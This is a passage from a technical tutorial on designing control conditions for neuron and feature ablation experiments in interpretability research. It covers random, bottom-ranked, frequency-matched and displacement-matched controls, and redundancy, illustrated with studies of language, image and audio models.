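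The models differed a lot in sensitivity. Removing 46 units from Gemma-2B lowered its score from 69.7 to 45.4, while removing 163 from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score only from 77.1 to 75.4. Removing a random 1% of Gemma-2B's units also lowered its score by more than nine points, averaged over three random sets. One of those sets may have happened to contain something important, but we can't tell from the average.

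The control doesn't rule out an effect of depth, because the language-selective units cluster in particular layers while the random units came from the whole model. The random set also doesn't match how often the same coordinate recurs across layers. A unit here is one coordinate of the residual stream after one layer, and the stream carries values forward, so the same coordinate may rank highly in several successive layers. Removing it from all of them would block it over a long stretch of the network, which a scattered random set would rarely do. A closer control would remove random coordinates in the same pattern of layers as the language-selective units.

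The experiment also doesn't show that the units serve language specifically. Without them, Llama-2-13B scored 51.4% on a benchmark where guessing gives 50%, and Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with repetitions of "fool". AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model this damaged can't do any task given in words. It would therefore be hard to tell damaged reasoning from a failure to understand the question.

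They applied the same method to reasoning and to theory of mind (working out what other people believe). The chosen units stood out from random ones in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for theory of mind. Removing the reasoning units from Phi-3.5-Mini lowered its maths score from 40.3% to 32.1%, while removing random units left it at 41.6%. Removing its theory-of-mind units lowered its score on questions about beliefs from 68.5% to 58.1%, but removing random units lowered it slightly further, to 57.3%.

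Some of the negative results are weak evidence about whether the units matter. Falcon-7B scored 24.8% on the maths questions before any ablation, about the same as guessing among four options, so ablation could hardly be expected to lower its score. The theory-of-mind ranking also used only ten stories of each kind, so some units could easily have ranked highly by chance.

### What bottom-ranked neurons test

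If a ranking is uninformative, ablating neurons from the bottom of the list should do about as much damage as ablating neurons from the top. To test this, a researcher ablates the lowest-ranked neurons in each layer, again matching the number of candidates in that layer. Taking the bottom of a whole-model list instead could mean comparing early layers with late ones.

The bottom of a ranking may contain dead neurons, which never fire, so setting them to zero changes nothing. Morcos and colleagues gave such neurons a selectivity index of 0, the lowest possible value. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, of which 100 are dead. Ablating the bottom 100 then does no damage, and ablating the top 100 will do more, even if the other 900 are in random order.

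*Faithfulness to Refusal* ranked rows in Gemma-3-12B by the average size of their output. Removing the bottom 10%, about 350,000 rows, left perplexity at its original value of 19.0. Removing the bottom 15% raised it to 680, and removing the bottom 20% raised it to about 39 trillion. The lowest 10% probably did almost nothing on the test text. The ranking was right to put those rows last, but that is not evidence that it put the active rows in a useful order.

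A researcher can avoid the problem by removing neurons that don't fire on the test inputs before selecting the bottom-ranked ones. Adding a random set also helps, as these invented damage figures illustrate.

| Top | Random | Bottom | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | The ranking only separates active neurons from inactive ones |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | The top neurons matter more than others |
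| 5 | 5 | 5 | Removing any neurons from these layers does this |

Scores that can be negative cause a different problem. If a researcher ranks neurons by their average activation on French minus their average on English, neurons about equally active on both score near zero and end up in the middle, while neurons selective for English end up at the bottom. These English neurons are mostly inactive on French text, so removing them does little there, and the French neurons look important by comparison. On a mixture of French and English, removing the English neurons may do as much damage as removing the French ones, which would make the ranking look worthless.

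Neurons from the middle of such a list make a better control. Removing the English neurons is still useful as a separate test, with the effect measured on both languages. If removing each language's neurons mainly harms that language, general damage can't easily explain both results.

Ranking by the absolute size of a probe weight keeps the English neurons away from the bottom but can put them at the top, since a large negative weight helps a probe as much as a large positive one. Dalvi and colleagues used absolute weights in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, which studied recurrent networks for translation and for text prediction. They compared the top and bottom of their rankings in two ways:

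- In the classifier, they kept only the top or bottom neurons, set the rest to zero and measured how well the trained probe could still predict a property such as part of speech. They also retrained the probe on the neurons they had kept.
- In the network itself, they set a growing share of neurons to zero from either end of the list. They measured the drop in translation quality, or the rise in perplexity for the text-prediction network.

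They used the classifier test for rankings of neurons for particular properties and the network test for rankings of general importance. The general ranking needed no labels. They hypothesized that separately trained networks share their important neurons, so they trained several copies of a network on different data and scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another copy. They report that the ablations supported their rankings.

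As with other probing results, the classifier test shows what information the neurons carry, but only the network test gives evidence about what the network uses.

### Stable rankings can still be wrong

*Faithfulness to Refusal* applied the top-against-bottom test to seven rankings in five models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Removing the top neurons in a good ranking should do a lot of damage, while removing the bottom ones should do little. The study also measured how stable the rankings were by checking how closely those from 8 sample texts agreed with those from 128.

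The rankings included weight size, average activation size, and a version of Wanda, a pruning method that multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input. Two others trace the model's output back to individual rows. Relevance propagation divides the output score among the rows layer by layer, and integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a zero baseline. Another ranking averages the ranks from these two. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, which had a perplexity of 10.6 before ablation.

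| Ranking | Stability (rank correlation) | Perplexity without bottom 30% | Perplexity without top 30% | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 | 1.0 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 | 1.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1,400,000 | 9.6 |
| Combined | 0.945 | 66 | 1,540,000 | 10.1 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 | 9.2 |
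| Random | | 762,286 | 645,432 | −0.2 |

The two most stable rankings, Wanda and average activation, were by far the worst of the five. *Faithfulness to Refusal* singles out average activation, but Wanda was even more stable, and removing its lowest-ranked rows did more damage than removing average activation's. In Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, removing those rows also did more damage than removing Wanda's highest-ranked ones. These results don't show how well Wanda works as a pruning method, because its designers meant it for single weights and the study adapted it to whole rows.

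High stability means only that a score hardly depends on which texts the researcher uses. Ranking neurons by their position in the layer would also be perfectly stable. Recomputing a ranking on fresh data is a good way to find results that were accidents of the sample, but it can't show that the score measures importance.

The study subtracts one perplexity from the other, but the last column of the table uses the difference in loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The difference in perplexity mostly reflects how badly the model breaks when the top-ranked neurons are removed, and it can make a poor ranking look good. Weight size, for example, has a perplexity gap of 976,135, about 70% of the 1.4 million for integrated gradients. But removing the 30% of neurons it ranked lowest also gave a perplexity of over a million. Its gap in loss is only 0.7, compared with 9.6 for integrated gradients.

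Depth also complicates these comparisons. Wanda and weight size give their highest scores to rows in late layers, while the two tracing methods and their combination give theirs to rows in early and middle layers. The bottom of Wanda's list therefore contains more early rows, and removing these may harm the model more, regardless of how they rank within their layer.

Comparing with random rows from the same layers separates the choice of layers from the choice of rows. The perplexity of 459 came from ablating random rows, with the same number in each layer as the bottom 30% of the relevance-propagation ranking. Ablating the ranking's own bottom 30% gave 830, so at this setting its large advantage over random rows from the whole model seems to come entirely from choosing the right layers. For integrated gradients, random rows from the same layers gave 1,301 and the ranking's own bottom rows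 gave 98, so its order within layers was informative too.

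## Comparing with neurons that fire equally often

Removing top-ranked neurons can do more damage than removing random neurons from the same layers just because the top-ranked ones fire more often. Setting a neuron to zero changes nothing on a token where its activation was already zero. Suppose one neuron fires on 30% of tokens and another on 1%, and removing either raises the loss by 0.1 on each token where it fires. Removing the first raises the average loss by 0.03 and removing the second raises it by 0.001, whatever the two neurons respond to.

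A frequency-matched control tests this explanation by comparing the candidates with other neurons that have about the same activation frequency. A neuron's activation frequency is the share of inputs or tokens on which its activation exceeds a chosen threshold.

### How scores favour active or rare neurons

Whether the candidates fire more or less often than random neurons depends partly on the score. Suppose a neuron has activation $h$ whenever it fires, and it fires on a share $p$ of French tokens and a share $q$ of other tokens. Then

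$$\text{difference of means} = h\,(p - q), \qquad \text{selectivity index} = \frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

The table compares a common neuron and a rare one, both with $h = 1$.

| Neuron | Fires on French tokens | Fires on other tokens | Difference of means | Selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 60% | 30% | 0.300 | 0.33 |
| Rare | 2% | 0.1% | 0.019 | 0.90 |

The difference of means can't exceed $hp$, so a neuron that rarely fires needs very strong activations to score highly. The index has no such limit, and neurons that fire only a few times can get a perfect index by chance.

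Comparing candidates with random neurons can therefore bias the result in either direction. Candidates chosen by difference of means probably fire more often than random neurons, which makes them look important even if their selectivity is irrelevant. Candidates chosen by the index probably fire less often, so ablating them could do less total damage than ablating random neurons, even if each firing matters more. Morcos and colleagues ranked units by selectivity alone, which may partly explain why they found that selective units mattered less than others in the early layers of their CIFAR-10 network.

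### Selectivity and activity in image networks

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) measured how selectivity and activity combine in four ImageNet networks: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. They used 50 classes for AlexNet and eight for the others. For each class, they calculated every unit's selectivity (its difference of means) and its activity (its average activation over all images).

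Within each layer, they divided the units into four equal groups by selectivity, then divided each of those into four by activity, giving 16 groups of equal size. They trained a linear probe on each group to recognise the class. Separately, they set the whole group to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of labels. If the correct class dropped from first to fourth, for example, the damage was three places.

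The probes were most accurate on groups at both ends of the selectivity scale. Units that respond much less to bookcases than to other things are useful to a bookcase probe because their low activity suggests that the image shows a bookcase. But removing these units had no effect on the network's ability to recognise bookcases, perhaps because they are already nearly inactive on bookcase images.

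Removing the group that was both most selective and most active did the most damage. In AlexNet and VGG16, removing neighbouring groups did much less damage, and few other groups mattered much. Removing the most selective and active group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the rank of bookcases by nearly 300 places. For juncos, a kind of small bird, the drop was at most 60 places in any layer and was largest in the penultimate one. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, removing this group still did the most damage, but other groups also mattered. In MobileNetV2, these included highly active groups in general.

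Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a weak relationship between selectivity and damage because they combined units with very different activity. If the four groups in the most selective strip caused drops of 40, 3, 2 and 1 places, the strip's average would be only 11.5, a poor estimate of the drop for any one group.

The experiment shows clearly that high selectivity isn't enough, because ablating most groups of selective units did little damage. It gives weaker evidence that high activity isn't enough. Each strip was divided by activity separately, and units with large activations tend to have large differences of means, so the most active quarter of the most selective strip may be more active than any other group in the grid. Separating the effects of selectivity and activity would require comparing selective and unselective units with the same activity.

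### Finding frequency-matched neurons

A researcher can build a matched control in five steps.

1. Choose a firing threshold. Zero is the natural choice if the activation function turns negative numbers into zero. Smooth activation functions rarely give exactly zero, so the threshold is partly arbitrary, and it is worth checking whether a higher one gives the same result.
2. Run the intact model on the inputs for the ablation test and measure how often each neuron fires.
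3. For each candidate, find the non-candidate in the same layer with the nearest frequency, and accept it if the difference is within a stated tolerance. Use each control neuron only once.
4. Set aside candidates that have no acceptable match, and measure the damage from the remaining candidates and their controls.
5. Report how many candidates had no match and how large the remaining differences in frequency are.

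The choice of inputs in step 2 matters because how often a neuron fires depends on the text. Suppose a candidate French neuron fires on 18% of French tokens and 2% of other tokens. On an equal mixture of the two, it fires on 10% of tokens, the same as a control neuron that fires on 10% of each. But if the ablation test uses only French text, the candidate fires nearly twice as often as the control.

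The scale used to measure the tolerance also matters. A difference of one percentage point is trivial between neurons that fire on 50% and 51% of tokens, but large between neurons that fire on 0.1% and 1.1%. One solution is to sort neurons by frequency and compare their positions in the list, where 0 is the rarest and 1 the most common. In an invented example, three candidates are at positions 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99, and their nearest available controls are at 0.51, 0.83 and 0.86, respectively.

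| Largest difference allowed | Candidates matched | Average remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 of 3 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 2 of 3 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 3 of 3 | 0.07 |

A strict tolerance gives closer matches but excludes candidates that have no close enough match. If the candidates are unusually active, the excluded ones will often be the most active, because few other neurons fire as much. The result then applies only to the remaining candidates, which may not represent the top of the list well.

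*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) used these three tolerances to match features learned by sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. It studied dominant features, which account for a large share of the total activation on an input. A language model read a description of each feature and tried to rank three examples by how strongly they activated it. It got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the rest.

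Dominant features might be harder to describe just because they fire more often. Zhang and Wang therefore matched features by their position in the frequency ranking, allowing maximum differences of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. The dominant features still scored lower on average. Reporting results at several tolerances would be good practice in ablation experiments too, since it shows whether the conclusion depends on one arbitrary choice. But Zhang and Wang measured how well descriptions predict activations, so their result doesn't show whether frequency explains ablation damage.

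Pairing each candidate with its nearest match also produces only one control set, while the $p$-value from the previous section requires many. A researcher can create more by choosing each match at random from all the neurons within the tolerance. These matches will be slightly further from the candidates in frequency, but comparing the candidates' effect with the variation between sets shows how unusual it is.

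### Why equal frequency may not be enough

Two neurons can fire equally often and still make very different contributions to the residual stream. For a neuron whose activation is zero when it isn't firing, the average squared size of the change from zero ablation is

$$f_u \, s_u^2 \, \lVert w_{\text{out},u} \rVert^2$$

where $f_u$ is its frequency, $s_u^2$ is its average squared activation when it fires, and $\lVert w_{\text{out},u} \rVert$ is the length of its outgoing weight vector. Suppose two neurons each fire on 10% of tokens. One has an activation of 1 and an outgoing vector of length 1, and the other has an activation of 3 and an outgoing vector of length 2. The average squared change is 0.1 for the weaker neuron and 3.6 for the stronger, a ratio of 36.

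*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) derives a version of this for sparse-autoencoder features. In the paper's setting, every feature's outgoing vector has length 1, so the squared size of an ablation is the sum of the feature's squared activations across the text. Ordinary neurons have outgoing vectors of different lengths, so matching them on activations alone leaves part of the difference in ablation size.

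Another difference between neurons is when they fire. Multiplying a neuron's activation $n$ by its gradient $g$ gives an estimate of its ablation effect, and the average of this estimate over many tokens has two parts:

$$\overline{n g} = \bar{n}\,\bar{g} + \text{cov}(n, g)$$

The covariance is large if the neuron tends to fire on the tokens where the output is most sensitive to it. The same paper shows that the size of the covariance relative to the product of the means is

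$$|\text{corr}(n, g)| \cdot \text{CV}(n) \cdot \text{CV}(g)$$

where CV is the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean. For a neuron that fires with constant strength on a share $f$ of tokens, $\text{CV}(n)$ is $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$. This is 1 for a neuron that fires half the time and about 10 for one that fires on 1% of tokens. If the correlation is 0.2 and $\text{CV}(g)$ is 1, the covariance is a fifth as large as the product of the means for the common neuron, but twice as large for the rare one. So a rare neuron's effect may depend more on firing at the right moments than on its average activity.

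Matched control neurons should fire as often as the candidates, but not at the same times. If the candidates fire when French matters and the controls fire equally often at other times, the difference in damage from ablating each group is evidence that the candidates' selectivity is important.

### Matching on activity in audio-language models

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) matched neurons on both frequency and average strength in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*. They studied models that take speech as input, and asked each model whether a person describing a picture was cognitively healthy or impaired. In each model, they ranked neurons by how much their firing frequency differed between the two groups, and took the top 0.5% for each group. Removing the neurons that fire more for healthy speakers should push the model towards answering "impaired", and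 removing the other set should push it towards "healthy".

They tested 24 sets of neurons, each against 20 random sets with the same number of neurons in every layer. Seven sets had significantly larger effects than the random ones on both the probability of answering "impaired" and its log-odds (the difference between the two answers' logits). The four sets with the largest effects shifted the log-odds by 1.6 to 2.6, compared with at most 0.17 on average for random sets. A shift of 1.6 multiplies the odds by about five.

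For the eight strongest sets, they also drew 20 control sets that matched the candidates in each layer on firing frequency and average activation. Six of the eight still had significantly larger effects than the controls. The table shows two of those six and the two that did not. Positive numbers are shifts towards "impaired", and the last column gives the mean and standard deviation of the shift across the 20 control sets.

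| Model and input | Group for which the removed neurons fire more | Shift from candidates | Shift from matched sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, speech and transcript | Healthy | +1.77 | −0.16 ± 0.76 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, speech and transcript | Impaired | −2.63 | −0.64 ± 0.86 |
| Kimi-Audio, speech only | Healthy | +0.79 | +0.15 ± 0.41 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, speech and transcript | Impaired | −0.83 | +1.60 ± 0.83 |

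In the last row, the candidates shifted the answers in the expected direction, but the matched sets typically shifted them about twice as far in the opposite direction. Without this control, a researcher could have reported a modest success.

The averages for the other matched sets are fairly close to zero, but their standard deviations are large. Removing very active neurons often shifts the answer a lot, sometimes towards "impaired" and sometimes towards "healthy", so the shifts largely cancel in the average. A candidate set's effect therefore has to be large relative to the spread of the matched sets' effects, not just much larger than their average. Even for the four strongest candidate sets, the evidence was much weaker than in the comparison with random neurons, with $p$-values of about 0.03 before correction for the number of tests.

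The match also covers only part of what determines each neuron's output. These models have gated layers, and Zhao and colleagues matched only the gate. The outgoing weights and the other factor in the activation could still differ between the candidates and their controls.

### Matching on strength

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied sparse-autoencoder features that respond to a single word and its variants. They set each feature to zero at the positions where it was active and measured the change in the model's logit for that word. Because they averaged only over those positions, a feature did not get a larger score just for firing more often.

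They compared each single-word feature with others from the same autoencoder whose average activation, when active, was within a factor of two of its own. Removing the single-word features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the comparison features in 178 of the 208 layers tested, across seven pairings of a model with a family of autoencoders. In two of the pairings, they also divided the features into quarters by activation strength. In the weakest quarter, the rank-biserial correlation was 0.27 to 0.43, where 0 means no difference and 1 means that removing the single-word feature lowered the logit more in every pair. In the strongest quarter it was 0.69 to 0.83. The effect was therefore larger for stronger features, but its presence in the weakest quarter suggests that activation strength doesn't account for all of it.

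However, the controls may have been a weak comparison. Cho and colleagues measured the controls' effects at the positions where the single-word features fired and found almost none, with a median change in the logit no larger than about 0.001 in any pairing. They take this as evidence that the ablation procedure does no general damage, which seems right. But matching on average strength doesn't ensure that a control feature is active at those positions, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing.

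The same problem can arise when researchers match neurons by average activation. Suppose one neuron activates at 10 on 1% of tokens and at zero on the rest, while another always activates at 0.1. Both average 0.1, but the average squared activation is 1 for the rare neuron and 0.01 for the constant one. If their outgoing vectors have equal length, the average squared change from zero ablation is 100 times larger for the rare neuron.

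*The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looked for sparse-autoencoder features that predict brain activity, measured with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), in people watching the sitcom *Friends*. The models predicted brain activity less accurately when these features were set to zero than when activation-matched features were. Setting the predictive features to zero also lowered one model's accuracy on a set of questions about images and sound by 9.6 percentage points.

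fMRI measures slow changes in blood flow, so matching on activations averaged over several seconds could be reasonable for the brain predictions. It would be a poor control for the questions, because a model's answer can depend on a few tokens, and two features with the same average can behave very differently on those tokens. One can check the match by comparing the size of each ablation's change token by token on the test inputs. If the sizes differ, the match has failed for that test, even if the averages agree.

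### Matching on the size of the change

The most direct approach is to match on displacement, which is how far the ablation moves what the neuron writes. If the replacement value is $a_u$, a suitable measure is

$$d_u = \lVert w_{\text{out},u} \rVert \sqrt{\overline{(n_u - a_u)^2}}$$

with the average taken over the test inputs. This combines frequency, strength and outgoing weight, and it works for any replacement value. It is particularly useful for mean ablation, where a neuron that fires constantly at the same strength has a displacement of zero despite its high frequency.

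*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* shows why displacement matters when comparing rankings. Its method selects neurons whose activations in one language overlap least with their activations in other languages. An older method uses only how often each neuron's activation is positive, so it misses a neuron whose activation is always positive in every language but much stronger in French.

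On Wikipedia text, removing the new method's neurons from Llama-3.1-8B did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to their own language as removing the older method's. The difference was largest for English, where removing the older method's English neurons did no measurable damage, while removing the new method's raised the loss on English by 1.47.

Both tests replaced each neuron's activation with its mean over the other languages. On English text, this is likely to be a large change, relative to normal variation, for a neuron with well-separated activations. It may be a very small change for a neuron that is positive slightly more often in English. Some of the 4.9-fold advantage could therefore come from making larger changes. The comparison per neuron doesn't correct for this, and it also assumes that the effects of neurons add up, which they often don't. A displacement-matched control for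 the English neurons would use other neurons from the same layers whose activations change by the same amount on English text.

Zhao and colleagues ran a test that does equalise the size of the change, although it shifts neurons instead of removing them. They shifted each candidate's activation by a multiple of the difference between its averages for healthy and impaired speakers. They also shifted random neurons, scaling the shifts so that the total in each layer had the same length as for the candidates. In Kimi-Audio, one of the larger shifts to the candidates changed the log-odds by 1.25, compared with an average of 0.01 for the random neurons. But individual random sets varied so much that no result was significant after correcting for the number of tests, including this one ($p$ = 0.007). Zhao and colleagues therefore rely on the ablations to support their claim that the neurons have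 a specific effect.

Size can matter even more when the intervention is on the input. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026), a study of models trained on electrical recordings from the brain, compared a filter that removes the alpha rhythm with a sham filter. It reports that the alpha filter changed the features' activation frequencies 7.33 times as much as the sham, on average over 27 configurations. When both filters distorted the signal by the same amount, the average ratio fell to 1.42, and it was above 1 in only 19 configurations.

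The result also depended on how the researchers measured size. Dividing the original responses by the change in the signal over time gave a ratio of 1.32, but dividing them by the energy removed gave 0.28, which would make the sham filter the more powerful one. Researchers comparing neurons face an equivalent choice between matching on activations alone and including the outgoing weights, and they should preferably make it before seeing the results.

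### When matching removes the effect

A control that resembles the candidates too closely may no longer test their selectivity. Suppose a researcher matches neurons on how often they fire in French text and, separately, in other text. A French neuron that fires on 18% of French tokens and 2% of others then needs a control with the same two rates, which is another French neuron. If removing the control does as much damage as removing the candidate, the result shows only that the ranking left out some French neurons that matter.

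This can happen by accident when the ablation test uses only French text. Some of the neurons that fire on 18% of French tokens will be French neurons that ranked just below the cutoff. To avoid them, the researcher can choose controls only from neurons with low selectivity. These controls fire on French about as often as the candidates do, but they also fire on everything else. This restriction leaves fewer possible matches, which is another reason to report how many candidates had no match.

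Zhao and colleagues make a related argument for treating random neurons as their main control. Their ranking used differences in activation frequency, so neurons with similar activation statistics share some of the difference between healthy and impaired speakers, and removing them may have some of the effect under study. Comparing with random neurons from the same layers tests whether influence over the answer is concentrated in the candidates, while comparing with activity-matched neurons helps to show why the candidates have that influence. If removing the candidates does more damage than removing random neurons but no more than removing matched ones, the candidates still matter to the output, but there is no evidence that their selectivity is the reason.

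Sometimes no close match exists. Cho and colleagues had selected their single-word features partly by how closely each feature's outgoing vector aligned with the word's embedding, the vector that represents the word at the model's input. To check whether this alignment caused the damage, they looked for other features with nearly the same alignment, within 0.02 on a scale where 1 means identical directions. In one set of autoencoders with about 16,000 features per layer, the typical single-word feature had at most two such matches. In the four layers they examined in Llama-3.1-8B, the typical one had none.

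They used the five nearest features instead, which left typical gaps in alignment of 0.18 and 0.51 in the two models. Removing the single-word features still did significantly more damage in eight of the nine layers tested. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the word's logit by 1.91 on average, compared with 1.32 for the controls. With a gap as large as 0.51, we can't tell from this comparison whether alignment explains the remaining difference. A stricter tolerance wouldn't help, because almost every feature that aligns so closely with a word is also a single-word feature.

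Even when good matches exist, the amount an effect shrinks after matching doesn't measure how much of it was due to activity. The brain-recording study warns against reading its fall from 7.33 to 1.42 that way. Matching changes which interventions or neurons are compared, and a network's response needn't be proportional to the size of a change. If damage is ten times the random average before matching and twice the control average afterwards, a researcher can say that ablating the candidates does more damage than ablating equally active neurons, but not that activity accounts for 80% of the damage.

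## Reading the results, including no effect at all

Suppose a researcher ranks the 3,072 neurons in one feed-forward layer by their selectivity for French and ablates the top 30. On held-out text, the loss rises by 0.40 on French and by 0.05 on English. The correct next token therefore typically gets about a third less probability than before on French, because $e^{-0.40} \approx 0.67$, and about 5% less on English.

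| Neurons removed | Average rise in loss on French | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30 | 0.40 | |
| Random sets from the same layer | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Bottom 30 | 0.01 | |

Only one random set in twenty raises the loss by more than 0.05, so losing 30 arbitrary neurons from this layer doesn't explain a rise of 0.40. The bottom-ranked result suggests that the ranking is informative, although it might only separate active neurons from inactive ones. The figures fit equally well whether the top 30 matter because they are selective for French or because they fire a lot on French text.

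The frequency-matched sets help to separate these explanations. Suppose that removing one raises the loss on French by 0.30 on average, with a 95th percentile of 0.45. At least one matched set in twenty does more damage than the candidates, so the experiment hasn't shown an effect of selectivity. It hasn't ruled one out either, because the sets vary so much that a real advantage of 0.10 would be hard to see. Drawing more matched sets would give a better estimate of this variation but wouldn't reduce it, so repeating the experiment in other layers or models would help more.

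Now suppose that the matched sets average 0.06, with a 95th percentile of 0.11. The candidates do nearly seven times as much damage as the average matched set and far more than almost any single set. This supports the claim that the candidates' selectivity matters, provided that the matched neurons don't also have much weaker activations or shorter outgoing vectors.

The 0.05 on English is limited evidence because neurons selective for French are mostly inactive on English, so the ranking almost guarantees a small effect there. A stricter off-target test would use text on which the candidates also fire, perhaps Spanish or Italian.

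The spread of the controls matters as much as their average. In an appendix to *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removing one chosen attention head from a model with 7 billion parameters lowered its accuracy on school mathematics from 68.8% to 1.4%. Removing three random heads from early layers, one at a time, changed accuracy by −1.2, +1.8 and −45.4 points. The average, a loss of 14.9 points, is far from all three results, and the paper rightly draws no conclusion from the comparison.

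### What each pattern supports

The table extends the French example to other possible results. The first two columns compare the damage to French from removing the candidates with the damage from removing each kind of control.

| Against random sets | Against frequency-matched sets | Damage to off-target tasks | What one can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | More | Little | French depends on these neurons more than on equally active ones, which supports a role for their selectivity |
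| More | More | About as much as to French | The neurons matter to the model in general, but not to French in particular |
| More | No more | Little | French depends on these neurons, but their activity could be the whole reason |
| Equal, and both do harm | Any | Any | Removing any neurons from these layers does this much harm |
| Less | More | Little | The candidates fire rarely, but matter more than other neurons that fire as rarely |
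| Neither does harm | Neither does harm | None | The experiment has not detected any dependence on these neurons |
| French improves, unlike with random sets | French improves, unlike with matched sets | Any | The neurons work against the right output on these texts, if fresh data give the same result |

Even the most favourable row doesn't show that the candidates are the neurons that matter most to French. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* looked for neurons specific to reasoning by subtracting each neuron's importance on other text from its importance on reasoning text. Removing the top 1% on this measure raised the loss on reasoning by 0.42, compared with at most 0.085 for random groups, so these neurons did matter. But removing the top 1% ranked by importance on reasoning text alone raised the loss by 0.70.

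### When removing the candidates changes nothing

Suppose instead that removing the top 30 neurons raises the loss on French by only 0.01. How much this rules out depends on how precise the measurement is. If the 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.03, the researcher can exclude any effect close to 0.40. If it runs from −0.40 to 0.42, the researcher can exclude very little.

A precise result near zero still doesn't show that the model makes no use of the neurons, because others may do the same job. Consider two neurons that each have an activation of 1 on French text and 0 on other text. Either is enough to trigger the output:

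$$\text{output} = \min(1,\; n_1 + n_2)$$

| Neurons removed | Output on French |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 |
| Both | 0 |

Both neurons have a perfect selectivity index, but removing either one alone doesn't change the output. Removing both makes the output the same for French as for other text. A gradient-based score would also miss both neurons because of saturation.

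Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for such pairs in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with 20 units in its first hidden layer. For some pairs, removing both units together did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. In one case, the network still recognised more than half of the sixes with either unit removed, but got those images wrong with both removed. Meyes and colleagues take this as evidence that the two units represent the same features.

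If removing either of two units leaves accuracy unchanged but removing both lowers it, redundancy is a plausible explanation, but the same pattern can occur without it. Suppose the right answer leads by a margin of 3, and two units that detect different things each contribute 2 to that margin. Removing either one leaves a margin of 1, so the answer is still right, but removing both leaves −1, so it is wrong. The effects on the margin add up (2 + 2 = 4), even though the effects on accuracy don't. To show redundancy, a researcher should check that removing both units reduces the margin by more than the sum of the reductions from removing each one alone.

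### Removing more and more neurons

Thirty candidates make 435 pairs to test, and redundancy may involve more than two neurons. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, instead removed neurons cumulatively, reasoning that most networks have so many spare neurons that losing one rarely matters. They trained fully connected networks on three sets of small images, with 35 to 50 copies of each network. They ranked the neurons once by mutual information with the class and once by a selectivity measure based on how differently a neuron behaves on its most distinctive class. They then removed neurons from the top or the bottom of each ranking and recorded the error on test images.

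The clearest case of redundancy was the fourth hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, which has 500 neurons. The network kept some ability to classify until about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons were removed, even though 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. A researcher who removed only the top 30 could easily have concluded that they were irrelevant. In the third hidden layer, by contrast, only about 70 of the 250 neurons were active, and removing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything.

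The result also depended on whether the ranking covered one layer or the whole network. When the ranking covered whole networks trained on digits with dropout, removing the neurons with the lowest mutual information did far more damage than removing random ones. Nearly all of these low-ranked neurons were in the first layer, where each neuron carries little information about the class, but later layers need them all to build more specific features. The damage therefore doesn't show that informative neurons are unimportant. Within single layers, removing informative or selective neurons generally did more damage than removing others, at least in networks whose activation function turns negative numbers into zero. The pattern was less clear in networks with other activation functions or batch normalisation.

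Amjad and colleagues describe this as an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within each group reverses in the pooled data. Differences between layers also explain part, but not all, of the negative correlation that Morcos and colleagues found.

Removing neurons cumulatively can't correct a ranking that misses neurons whose information is useful only in combination. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two neurons that are each on or off at random, where the class is A if exactly one is on and B otherwise.

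| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | B |
| 0 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 0 | A |
| 1 | 1 | B |

Neither neuron alone provides any information about the class, so both have a mutual information and a selectivity index of zero. But ablating either one reduces the network to guessing. Neurons like these would appear in the bottom-ranked control, where the damage from ablating them might make a researcher think the procedure had gone wrong.

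For the French neurons, cumulative removal would mean ablating the top 30, then the top 60, then the top 120, and so on. Any network fails once it has lost enough neurons, so each step needs random and matched control sets of the same size. If ablating the candidates does almost no damage up to 60 neurons but far more than the controls at 120, redundancy is a good explanation for the earlier null result. The finding then applies to the 120 neurons as a group rather than to the original 30.

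### Self-repair

Redundant neurons can work side by side, as in the two-neuron example. Removing a component can also change later layers' behavior in a way that offsets the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

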